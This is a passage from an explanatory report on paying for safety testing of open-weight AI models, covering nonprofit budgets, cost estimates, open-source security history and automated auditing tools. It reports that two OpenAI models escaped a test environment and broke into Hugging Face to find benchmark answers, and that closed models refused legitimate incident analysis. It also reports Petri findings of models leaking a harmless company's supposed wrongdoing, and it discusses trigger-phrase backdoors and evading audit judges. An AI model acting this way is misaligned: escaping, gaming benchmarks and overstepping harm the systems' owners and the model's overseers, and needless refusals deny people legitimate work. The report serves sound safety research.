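This list is incomplete, the amounts cover different periods, and some money may be counted twice, since FAR.AI's $12 million came from Open Philanthropy. Still, the difference between general and dedicated funding is large. General grants help open-model research because most outside safety researchers use open models for at least some of their work. But a researcher with a grant to study deception in an old Llama model has no duty to test the next Kimi model.

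### EleutherAI's small budget

EleutherAI had an annual budget of less than $3 million in early 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). The article lists Open Philanthropy, the Omidyar Network, Hugging Face and Stability AI as backers. If a backer providing a quarter of the budget withdrew, EleutherAI would lose up to $750,000 a year, enough to pay several researchers.

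A well-known venture capitalist offered to raise $100 million for EleutherAI if the group gave up its non-profit status, but its leaders refused. Its executive director, Stella Biderman, says foundations still ask how they can be sure that EleutherAI won't "pull an OpenAI", meaning start as a non-profit and later turn commercial.

Low pay makes it harder to keep experienced people. Biderman says that employees who left for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tripled or quadrupled their pay. When a maintainer leaves, EleutherAI loses both their labor and their knowledge of why an old test works as it does.

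Besides its research and software, EleutherAI runs an annual mentoring programme for researchers and a joint programme with FAR.AI on safety during the initial training of open-weight models. The computing contract for *Deep Ignorance* was $476,000, equal to at least 16% of EleutherAI's annual budget. A group this size can carry out an ambitious project with outside help, but not one for every important model.

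### Ai2 and its main backer

Ai2 is far richer but depends even more on one source. Its revenue grew from $53 million in 2021 to $205.8 million in 2024, according to the tax records in ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*. Contributions made up 99% of the 2024 total. It spent $145.4 million that year on work ranging from language models to wildlife conservation, and only part of that went to safety.

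At the end of 2024, Ai2 had net assets of $81.5 million, enough for nearly seven months at that year's rate of spending. A year earlier, its net assets would have covered about two months. With reserves this small, Ai2 has to take any change in its main donor's priorities seriously.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded Ai2, and his company and later his estate paid for it. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Allen's instructions. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reported in March 2026 that the fund was replacing general annual support with money for individual proposals. People familiar with the change expected it to favour practical uses of AI over building open general-purpose models. A spokesperson for the fund said that Ai2's work and mission "remain the same" and that the fund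 was still developing its strategy.

Farhadi had announced his departure that month. Bill Hilf, Ai2's board chair, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit" and that the board had to consider whether such work was the best use of donations. Microsoft also hired Hanna Hajishirzi, a co-leader of the OLMo project, and Ranjay Krishna, who led work on Ai2's models for images and text.

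Nathan Lambert, who led much of OLMo's later-stage training, left too. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he writes that fully open methods for this stage are about as far behind the leading companies as they have ever been, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, safety researchers who need a complete record of training will increasingly have to work on models that differ from the ones people use.

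Ai2 is still working on open models. All its programmes for 2026 had funding before Farhadi left. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia are also backing a five-year, $152 million project led by Ai2 to build open models for science. In May, interim chief executive Peter Clark said that open models "remain fundamental" to the institute and that the project was a big part of its plans to study how models behave (Ai2, 2026).

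That project averages about $30 million a year, or a fifth of Ai2's spending in 2024. It makes Ai2 less dependent on the Allen money but more dependent on the US government and on a company that sells AI chips. Google agreed in November to give Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a weather model into a climate tool (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). Ai2 plans to publish the training code, so the grant supports openness, but it pays for climate research, not AI safety.

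### What a year of testing would cost

To test every major open model for hacking skills, biological knowledge, weak safeguards and misbehaviour, an independent group would download each model's weights, test the released version, and then test a copy trained not to refuse.

Staff would probably cost more than computing. Two Ai2 job advertisements give a rough range for pay. *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology* offers a postdoctoral researcher $159,650 a year, and *Lead Technical Program Manager, Robotics* offers a base salary of up to $239,760. Adding 30% for benefits, taxes and office costs gives about $208,000 to $312,000 per person per year. The low and high estimates below use the ends of this range, and the middle estimate uses $260,000.

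The computing estimates use the same $4 an hour per processor as before. Twenty-four processors, or three standard machines, can hold a compressed copy of Kimi K3. Retraining all of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters by standard methods would take about 560 processors, so only the high estimate includes it. The others assume cheaper ways of removing refusals.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
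| Staff | 4 people for 6 weeks | 6 people for 10 weeks | 10 people for 12 weeks |
| Staff cost | $96,000 | $300,000 | $719,000 |
| Processors | 24 for 2 weeks | 64 for 4 weeks | 64 for 8 weeks, plus 560 for 1 week |
| Computing cost | $32,000 | $172,000 | $720,000 |
| Cost per model | $128,000 | $472,000 | $1.44 million |
| Major releases a year | 12 | 28 | 35 |
| Cost per year | $1.5 million | $13.2 million | $50 million |

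The number of releases a year depends on what counts as major. Twelve would cover only one leading model a month. RAND's review found 37 model families in 16 months, or about 28 a year. If eight large developers each released a model every 12 weeks, as Moonshot has done, the total would be about 35 a year.

The staff times are guesses, and doubling them would add $8.4 million to the middle estimate. The estimate also leaves out the cost of writing new secret tests, running experiments with human volunteers and examining derivative models. But other factors could lower the cost, since most models are smaller than K3, a permanent team could reuse its software, and the public institutes already do some of the hacking tests.

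An annual budget in the millions or low tens of millions seems realistic for a specialist testing organisation. As a rough check, METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. That would pay for about 17 evaluations at the middle cost per model, although METR also does other research.

The low estimate is about half of EleutherAI's 2025 budget. The middle estimate is about as much as the AI Safety Fund has raised since late 2023, and a third of Open Philanthropy's 2025 call. A single large foundation could therefore pay for the tests, but only by giving up a lot of other safety research. Thinking Machines would have to award 264 grants of the maximum size to match the middle estimate, and those grants are credits, which can't pay the staff.

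The sums look smaller next to what developers spend. The middle estimate for all 28 models equals 9% of Ai2's total spending in 2024, and the cost of one evaluation equals 0.3%. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that DeepSeek said it spent about $6 million training the model that made it famous. One evaluation would have added 8% to that training cost and a smaller percentage to the company's full costs.

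On this evidence, the money set aside for open-model safety is probably not enough to test every major release well. It might cover the low estimate, at least for a year. The larger general funds could cover the middle estimate, but their managers have promised the money to a much wider range of work.

### Why those who benefit don't pay

A published safety evaluation helps everyone who uses the model, whether or not they helped pay for it. Economists call people "free riders" if they benefit without contributing. If enough people wait for others to pay, nobody does the work, even when it would be worth far more than it costs.

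For example, suppose a $472,000 evaluation would save each of 1,000 companies $2,000 of its own testing. Together they would save $2 million, more than four times the cost. But a company that paid the whole bill would lose $470,000, while the other 999 would get the results for free. Each company could reasonably run a few cheap tests by itself instead, which would produce the wasteful repetition that Mangal describes.

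Open weights make the problem worse. A closed developer that pays for a convincing safety test can keep the extra sales it brings in. But if Moonshot pays for one, any host that sells access to the same Kimi model can advertise the result. A host that pays for its own test has to raise its prices or accept a lower profit, while its rivals sell an identical model without that cost. A bad result mostly hurts the developer's reputation.

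Donors can free-ride too. Every foundation that cares about AI safety benefits if lm-eval keeps working, but each can leave it to another to pay for the upkeep. A foundation may also prefer to fund a new project that it can show its board, rather than another year of repairs.

However, free riding doesn't stop all contributions. A government may pay for a test because it would bear much of the cost of a major attack. Nvidia supports open models partly because people need chips to run them. This gives it more reason to support building models than testing them, since a more capable model can increase chip sales even if nobody has checked whether it is safe.

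Customers may also be willing to pay for some kinds of safety. In *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, Nagle (2025) suggests that some organisations choose closed models because they trust the brand or get contractual assurances. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 26% named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge with open models, and 18% had difficulty evaluating or comparing them. An independent test could help an open developer win those customers.

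But customers will mostly pay for protection from harm to themselves. A bank has good reason to check whether a model leaks account details or follows malicious instructions hidden in an email. It gains little from a $472,000 study that also tests whether a criminal could use the same model to make a pathogen. Customers could therefore pay for many security tests and still leave the most dangerous misuse untested.

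### Contributions from commercial users

Companies that save money by using open models could put a small share of those savings toward safety testing. The middle testing budget would take about 1% to 4% of what Nagle and Yue estimate users already gain, so affordability isn't the main obstacle.

Collecting the money is harder. Voluntary contributions would not solve the free-rider problem, though a few large hosts might pay to show customers that they take safety seriously. A developer could require payment in its licence, much as Moonshot already asks large hosts for a separate agreement. But open-source licences must allow free redistribution, and a compulsory fee would conflict with that. The developer would also receive the money and decide how much went to outside testers.

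Hosts that paid testers directly would also gain influence over them. A host that earns most of its income from one model would not want to fund a report in which testers advised customers to avoid that model. It could favour tests of reliability and data protection, which help sales, over tests of misuse. Small contributions from many companies would reduce each company's influence, but someone would have to persuade them to pay.

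### A shared foundation

A foundation could collect the money, decide which models to test and publish all the results. Nagle, who advises the Linux Foundation as its chief economist, wants that organisation to support neutral testing and build trusted shared infrastructure for open models. He has an interest in recommending his own employer, but pooling the money would mean that no donor had to pay for a whole evaluation and testers did not have to seek a new grant for every release.

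Companies and philanthropists jointly paid for the AI Safety Fund, which the Meridian Institute managed independently of the companies. When Meridian closed, the companies' own industry body took over management. There is no evidence that this changed which research the fund supports, but it removed the separation that had protected the fund's independence.

The fund's corporate backers also sell closed models that compete with Kimi and GLM. If they paid for tests of Chinese open models, readers would have reason to wonder why those models were chosen, even if the testers did excellent work. A foundation funded only by open-model companies would have the opposite bias. Taking money from both groups and from philanthropists would help, as would barring donors from choosing the model, the tester or the publication date.

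Donors can also have mixed interests. The Omidyar Network supports EleutherAI and took an ownership stake in Anthropic in 2024, with the stated aim of helping Anthropic keep its ethical commitments. This doesn't mean that the network interferes with EleutherAI's research, but such overlaps are why a foundation for testing open models should publish its donors' investments as well as their gifts.

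### Public laboratories

Public funding makes sense because the benefits of preventing a serious attack are spread so widely, and taxpayers already pay for AISI and CAISI. A government can also fund unprofitable tests year after year and give its testers access to secret information about weapons. If the backers of Ai2's $152 million project spent another 5% of its average yearly funding on independent testing, they would cover the low estimate.

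Public laboratories would depend less on companies but more on politics. A government might want its rivals' models tested before its own companies' models, or keep a worrying result secret. It can also cut the budget. US science agencies would have to find the money while federal research funding was falling. Several countries could share the work and publish their results, so that the work would continue if one government changed its mind.

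A public laboratory could also give a university or non-profit a five-year contract to maintain tests and rerun them on each new model. The non-profit would gain steadier income, but its staff might become reluctant to criticise the agency that decides on the next contract.

### Developers paying for independent tests

Developers could pay for tests of their own models before they publish the weights. This would put the cost on the organisation that creates the risk and can still delay the release. At the middle estimate, a developer with four major releases a year would pay about $1.9 million. A company that can train models close to the frontier should be able to afford that, but most of the small teams on Hugging Face could not, so a sensible rule would exempt small models and minor modifications.

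A tester might go easy on a developer that is paying it. The developer could also choose a lenient tester, limit the tester's access or use a confidentiality agreement to hide the results. Even an honest tester might soften a conclusion if it needed the company's business next year. Credits create a weaker form of the same problem, since Thinking Machines decides which researchers receive its grants and suggests what they should study.

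Developers could instead pay a fixed fee into a common fund before each major release. An outside body would then assign a tester, who would publish the findings whatever they were. The developer would still pay for the testing but would lose most of its control over the result. A voluntary scheme would probably attract only the more careful companies, so a regulator or the big hosting platforms would have to require payment.

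Such fees would not cover everything. Someone who anonymously uploads a model without safeguards won't pay, and a fee for one release would not fund lm-eval's maintenance for the next five years. Public or philanthropic money would still have to cover upkeep, tests of older models, and work on derivatives that nobody takes responsibility for.

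## What does the history of open-source software security suggest?

Supporters of open models often argue that a system becomes safer when many people can inspect it. The idea comes from open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The programmer Eric Raymond wrote in the 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people look at a program, someone will easily spot each mistake.

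On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies applied this argument to AI in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter to policymakers. They point out that open-source software supports most of the internet, and say it has shown that transparency can be more secure than secrecy. They expect the same of open weights, because many researchers can test and strengthen the models. The companies concede that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability.

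The letter makes one claim about inspection and another about access, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other. For example, a hospital might need a strong model on its own machines during a cyberattack even if nobody has inspected that model well.

### Who signed the letter

About 270 organisations signed, including Amazon, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Mozilla and several investment firms. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although both offer mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that more capable open-weight models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release.

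Ai2 and Thinking Machines both publish open models and are also missing from the list, so a missing name doesn't prove opposition. Axios observes that a company's position often follows from how it makes money. Anthropic, for example, sells access to models that only it controls.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. In April 2014, researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon disclosed a flaw in it that became known as Heartbleed.

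The flaw was in a feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was true. An attacker could send a single character, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive that character plus nearly 64 kilobytes of adjacent data from the server's memory. That data could include passwords or the secret key that protected the whole site.

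The faulty code had been public for about two years. Most major companies used OpenSSL, according to LinuxInsider, but hardly anyone paid for its upkeep. MIT Technology Review reported that 11 developers donated much of their time to the project, and that the foundation handling its contracts employed one full-time developer. Donations the previous year totaled $2,000.

The foundation also earned money from companies that wanted support or particular features. Its president, Steve Marquess, told Portside that this work left no room for code audits and security reviews, which he called "the unsexy activities". OpenSSL had never had a security audit. After Heartbleed, small donors sent $9,000, according to ZDNet's *Core Infrastructure Initiative just first step in open source funding*. Marquess thought companies and governments should be paying instead. He was surprised only that such flaws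 did not happen more often.

Publishing the code had allowed people to inspect it but had not given them time to do so. Skilled engineers whose employers paid them to work on security eventually found the flaw.

### Xz Utils

Xz Utils is a set of file-compression tools included in most Linux systems. In 2022 its maintainer, Lasse Collin, was running it as an unpaid hobby and told users that long-term mental health problems limited how much he could do. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had been sending helpful fixes since late 2021. Other accounts, probably controlled by the same attacker, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and began publishing new versions.

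In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version of xz with a backdoor that would let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on some Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. Freund traced the delay to xz and announced the discovery on 29 March, about five weeks after the release. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers use.

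Both sides can cite this case. Freund could trace the delay to its cause because the software was open to examination, and other engineers worked out much of the backdoor within days. But Freund was measuring speed, not reviewing xz for security, so the discovery depended partly on luck. The backdoor was also hidden where reviewers were unlikely to look. The attacker had disguised its main parts as compressed test files and put the script that activated them in the release package but not in the public code repository.

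An overworked maintainer who accepts help from strangers can give an attacker access to the project. The few people who maintain AI testing software, such as lm-eval, face the same risk. Someone who gained control of lm-eval could change how it scores answers so that a dangerous model looked harmless.

### What shared funding achieved

A few weeks after Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative to fund software the internet depends on. Nineteen companies pledged almost $4 million, according to OpenForum Europe, or about $205,000 each on average.

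The Linux Foundation reported that the initiative paid two of OpenSSL's main maintainers, Steve Henson and Andy Polyakov, and arranged the team's first meeting in 15 years. The initiative also supported OpenSSH, which secures remote logins, and software that keeps computers' clocks accurate. In 2016 it worked with Google to launch OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests programs for crashes by feeding them huge numbers of malformed inputs. By Google's count, the service had helped find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by 2023.

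The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a membership body within the Linux Foundation, took over this role in 2020. It produces tools, training and guidance. Its recent work includes a guide to finding and fixing flaws with AI, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members and Expands AI Security Resources*.

Shared funding has also grown. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million for open-source security from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, a related grant programme, manage the money. The total is close to the $13.2 million middle estimate for a year of testing every major open model. Companies can evidently raise that much together even when they compete and disagree about open weights.

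It is harder to say how much safer this money has made open-source software. OpenSSL clearly gained staff, and the flaws that OSS-Fuzz finds can be counted, but nobody knows how many attacks the extra maintainers prevented. OpenForum Europe considered it too early to judge the initiative a year after Heartbleed. A shared fund can rescue a well-known project and still miss one that people use without noticing. Ten years after companies started paying for critical software, one unpaid volunteer was still maintaining xz, a tool on most Linux systems.

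The main difficulty may also have shifted from finding flaws to repairing them. The Linux Foundation launched another initiative, Akrites, in June 2026 to coordinate how people find, repair and disclose flaws in critical software, as Converge Digest's *Linux Foundation Launches Akrites for Open Source Vulnerability Response* (2026) reports. Varun Badhwar, whose company Endor Labs is a founding member, said in the Linux Foundation's announcement that fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed flaws from recent months had been patched. Endor Labs sells security products, so it benefits when people see the problem as urgent. But if the figure is even roughly right, adding inspectors will mostly add to the backlog of unrepaired flaws until there are more people to repair them.

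### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's internal network. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it used a malicious dataset to run its own code on a machine that processed uploads. It then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend. It reached some internal datasets, but the company found no sign that it had altered any public models.

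Hugging Face wanted AI agents to analyse the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading closed models through their APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that the models it tried first, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, refused a large part of the work.

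The company then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Staff used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The analysis took hours instead of days, and the log, which contained stolen credentials, never left the company's systems.

The intruder was a pair of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. One reason the software company Red Hat gave for signing the July letter was that closed models had caused the problem and an open one had helped to solve it.

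The intrusion is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a capable model they can run themselves. It is weak evidence that inspecting models makes them safer, because Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 as a tool and did not have to find or fix anything in the model. GLM-5.2 was useful partly because it would work with exploits, but this also makes it useful to attackers, who can download it too. CAISI had found in its own tests that the model never refused to develop an exploit.

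Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Closed companies could reduce the problem by giving vetted investigators a less restricted version, though the investigators would still have to send sensitive logs to someone else's servers. Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the analysis, and describes closing the security hole and rebuilding the affected machines as separate work. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) goes further and attributes the repair itself to open models.

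### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Eleven days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop and share open tools for securing AI. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* cites the incident as proof that defenders need open models. The Linux Foundation listed 37 founding members, including Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, Hugging Face and Thinking Machines. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

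The Stack notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are not members of the alliance. Anthropic does take part in the older Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), where one of its employees co-chairs the technical committee, according to CoSAI. For open models, the absence of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai from Nvidia's list of partners matters more. The alliance can study a flaw in GLM-5.2, but Z.ai, the company best placed to correct it in the next version, is not a member.

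Members have contributed dozens of tools, including these:

| Contributor | Tool | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Garak | Checks a model for jailbreaks, data leaks and hidden instructions that can hijack it |
| Microsoft | RAMPART | Turns red-team findings and real incidents into tests that run again after each software change |
| Hugging Face | Safetensors | Stores weights in a file that cannot run code when someone opens it |
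| Cognition | A trustworthiness evaluation | Measures alignment and security risks in models derived from open ones |
| Uber | ADR | Reconstructs what an AI agent did, from the prompt to the result |

Most of the tools protect the software around a model, such as the agent that carries out the model's instructions, and few deal with dangerous knowledge in the weights. Cognition's evaluation is especially relevant because hardly anyone tests derivative models. Several of the best-known tools, including Garak and Safetensors, are older than the alliance, so a long list of contributions does not show how much new work the alliance has prompted.

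The alliance began without a published charter, governing board or budget. Nvidia named partners and tools in its launch announcement but did not explain who would settle disagreements or decide what to build. Alan Shimel, who runs the technology publisher Techstrong, argued that the alliance needed a neutral host organization. In *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) also found it "a little troubling" that one company largely directed the group.

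Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, about five weeks after the launch, and the Linux Foundation (2026) issued a press release on 14 September. Vaughan-Nichols expects companies to contribute more readily now that Nvidia is no longer in charge. The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, invites new members and feedback on a draft but still lists no board or charter.

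### A system for reporting incidents

The draft, for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), is the alliance's main joint product so far. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). They modeled it on NASA's system for reporting aviation safety problems.

Members would have to report when an AI system entered somebody else's computers without permission or exposed confidential information, and they would also report certain near misses. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a member would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. Where appropriate, it would publish the basic facts within 30 days, and it would report on repairs within 90. SAFE would look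 for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them.

The rules would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion if OpenAI had been a member. They state that believing an environment was simulated does not remove the duty to report.

Aviation gives people a stronger reason to report incidents than SAFE does. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to NASA, whereas SAFE offers companies no formal legal protection. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. But SAFE was still a proposal when Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) described it in September, so few companies have yet had to choose between sharing an embarrassing incident and hiding it.

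SAFE could partly provide the shared reporting service that Longpre and colleagues called for, since it would notify affected organisations and publish tests that others could reuse. But it is designed for incidents, so a safeguard failure that a researcher finds in a laboratory may not qualify for reporting. It would also collect little information about misuse on private machines, because their owners are unlikely to join.

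### Where the comparison holds

Much of the work on open models is ordinary software work. Lm-eval, Inspect and the programs that load and run models are code that people can read, test and patch, so the lessons of OpenSSL and xz apply to them. Projects need paid maintainers, a second person to check each change, and control over who can publish a release. Safetensors is a good example of a lasting fix. Some older weight formats could run hidden code when someone opened the file, and safetensors removed that danger for everyone who adopted it.

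Both fields also rely on shared parts. The Linux Foundation cites estimates that between 76% and 99% of commercial software contains open-source components. Similarly, thousands of derivative models come from a few original ones, and many laboratories use the same test software. A mistake in a shared part is therefore more dangerous, and fixing it is more valuable.

The history also suggests that companies will sometimes contribute money and staff despite the free-rider problem. The telecommunications company Ericsson, for example, promised both to Akrites. But OpenSSL received large contributions only after a disaster that affected many companies at once. A fund for testing open models might likewise have to wait for a serious incident.

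The argument for having many inspectors is strongest for model flaws that hurt the person running the model, such as a weakness that lets hidden instructions hijack a company's AI agent. Outside testers, the developer and the user all want such a flaw fixed, as they did with Heartbleed.

### Where it breaks down

An expert who reads the faulty lines in OpenSSL can see that a length check is missing and work out what will happen. Nobody can read a model's billions of parameters that way. Researchers with the weights can test a suspicion about a model, but they usually need to know what to look for. Most open-weight models are also released without their training data and code, which makes them more like a free program without its source code than like OpenSSL.

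The xz attacker had to hide the backdoor in a few unreadable files, but all of a model's weights are unreadable. Someone could train a model to behave well until a certain phrase appears in the prompt, and reviewers would have little chance of finding that phrase by inspecting the weights. They could test the model's behaviour instead, and thousands of testers would cover more prompts than ten, but they couldn't try every possible prompt.

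Repairs to models are also less certain than repairs to software. The developers of OpenSSL fixed Heartbleed by adding a check to a small piece of code, and could then confirm that the attack no longer worked. A developer who trains a dangerous ability out of a finished model can't be sure it is gone, as the failures of unlearning and circuit breaking showed.

Old copies cause problems in both fields. Almost three years after Heartbleed was disclosed, the search engine Shodan still found about 200,000 vulnerable services online. But people who run an old version of OpenSSL mainly endanger themselves and their customers, so most have a reason to update. People who want to misuse a model have a reason not to, and can keep the least safe version they find.

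This also makes it less useful to delay announcing a weakness. Software researchers usually tell the maintainers first, often allow 90 days for a fix, and then publish. The delay works because users can install the fix before most attackers know about the flaw. With open weights, a delay gives the developer time to improve the next model but doesn't fix the copies attackers already have.

How much harm publication does depends on the finding. A new jailbreak for GLM-5.2 gives attackers little, since anyone with the weights can cheaply train away its refusals. A method that greatly improved a model's ability to design a pathogen would be much more useful to them, and there may be no quick defence against it. Instead of publishing such a method, researchers could share it only with the developer and a public institute like AISI, which could help governments prepare. But then most of the people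 who inspect open models could not check whether the finding was right.

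## Can AI systems supply the missing labour?

Staff pay makes up almost two-thirds of the middle cost estimate for evaluating one major open model. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) can already do some of the staff's work for hundreds of dollars. They are good at running tests someone else has designed, but much worse at choosing what to test or noticing that a result is wrong.

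### How an automated audit works

Petri is a free tool that has one AI model test another. Anthropic released it in October 2025, and a non-profit, Meridian Labs, has since taken over its development. A tester starts with a "seed", a short written description of a situation to try. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool comes with more than 170 seeds, including one about flattering a user who is having a manic episode.

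A model called the auditor turns the seed into a conversation. It invents the user, writes the background instructions and exchanges up to 30 turns with the model under test. It also fakes the results of any tools the tested model uses, so that model might search a mailbox that doesn't exist. When the tested model resists, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach.

A third model, the judge, reads the whole record, including the attempts the auditor abandoned. It scores 38 features, such as sycophancy, from 1 to 10 and cites the messages behind the scores. Several of the scores are about the audit itself, and Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* tells users to check those first, because a badly built scenario can make the others meaningless.

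In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. The open-weight Kimi K2 had one of the worst scores for misaligned behaviour, about level with the closed GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models, working as agents inside a fictional company, tried to expose its "wrongdoing" even when the company was doing something harmless, such as dumping clean water in the ocean. Anthropic then varied the story and found that models tried to expose the company less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act. Without the tool, a person would have had to write the emails and documents for each version.

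### How well the judges agree with people

The best figures on how closely AI scores match human ones come from Bloom, a related tool that measures one chosen behaviour in depth and is now part of Petri. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models' scores for 40 transcripts with scores given by hand. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus agreed with people most often about the very good and very bad transcripts.

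Forty transcripts is a small sample, especially for 12 behaviours. The team had also adjusted the judge's instructions to correct mistakes that the Claude models made, which probably helped those models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was one of two models that looked less suitable as judges.

Gupta and colleagues also instructed ten models to behave in odd ways and checked whether Bloom could tell them from normal ones. It could in nine cases. In the tenth, the normal model promoted itself about as much as the one told to do so. This is a good result for quirks a model doesn't try to hide, but it is little evidence that Bloom would catch a model that conceals its behaviour.

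The choice of auditor also matters, because a poor one can make a badly behaved model look fine. When GPT-5 ran the conversations for one quirk, the altered model scored only about one point above the normal one. With other auditors, the gap was about six points.

AI judges are probably less reliable in specialised subjects. RAND describes expert grading as slow and expensive, but finds that existing AI judges are biased and that their grades differ from experts', particularly in scientific and safety-critical fields. For example, a judge that can detect flattery may be unable to assess whether a laboratory protocol would work.

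### What a run costs

Meridian Labs says a full audit typically takes a few hours and "a non-trivial API spend", but doesn't give a sum. The prices of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest closed models, allow a rough estimate. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written.

The table assumes 170 conversations of 30 turns each. Every turn adds 1,000 tokens, half of them written by the auditor, and the judge writes 2,000 tokens about each conversation.

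| Work | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor rereads the conversation at every turn | 79 million | $632 |
| Auditor writes its messages | 2.6 million | $102 |
| Judge reads each record once | 5.1 million | $41 |
| Judge writes its scores and reasons | 0.3 million | $14 |
| Total | | $789 |

The total leaves out the cost of running the tested model. Long simulated documents or extra reasoning could make it several times higher, while cheaper models or discounts for repeated text would lower it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a more thorough comparison that used two auditors and three judges, producing 362 transcripts and 1,086 sets of scores for each tested model. On the same assumptions, that would cost about $1,900.

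Reading the transcripts costs more than producing them. Anthropic found Petri most valuable when people also read the transcripts carefully. Reading 170 transcripts at 15 minutes each takes more than 42 hours, or about $5,300 of staff time at the middle salary estimate. A group that skips the reading saves most of the money but has to rely on the judge model's scores.

### Work that agents can take over

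Writing new tests has become much quicker. Gupta and colleagues needed only a few days to plan, refine and generate tests of four behaviours for 16 models. Testers can also save the seeds and rerun them on every release. Anthropic has used Petri to assess each new Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI has made it a major part of testing whether models would sabotage AI research. An independent group could run the same seeds on the day a new Kimi or GLM comes out, which would cut the lag for this kind of evaluation from weeks to days.

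Repairing test software is mostly programming, which agents do well. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 455* (2026) that most people he meets at the leading AI companies now code entirely through AI, and increasingly have it write the tests and check the code. Agents could do many of the repairs to lm-eval that fall mainly to one person, such as correcting a dataset's address or changing how the software extracts an answer. A person would still need to review changes to the scoring, where a mistake could hide a dangerous ability.

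Measurements of how much AI speeds up research are harder to find than impressions of it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compared two models, it doesn't measure how much AI helps people who had none before. The result also comes from a task where performance can be judged by timing the script.

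Agents could also triage flaw reports. At DEF CON, judges had to check whether participants' claims matched their data. With an open model, an agent can run the reported prompts on the same weights, discard failures that don't recur and group duplicates. Agents would be less reliable at deciding whether a strange chemical formula is dangerous, which the human judges also found difficult.

Agents should be better at repeating published experiments than at original research, because somebody has already chosen the question and the method. The best evidence for this is indirect. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that agents completed all the engineering for two research projects without human help. Replication is mostly this kind of engineering, though when a result does not replicate, someone must still work out why.

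### Where agents still fall short

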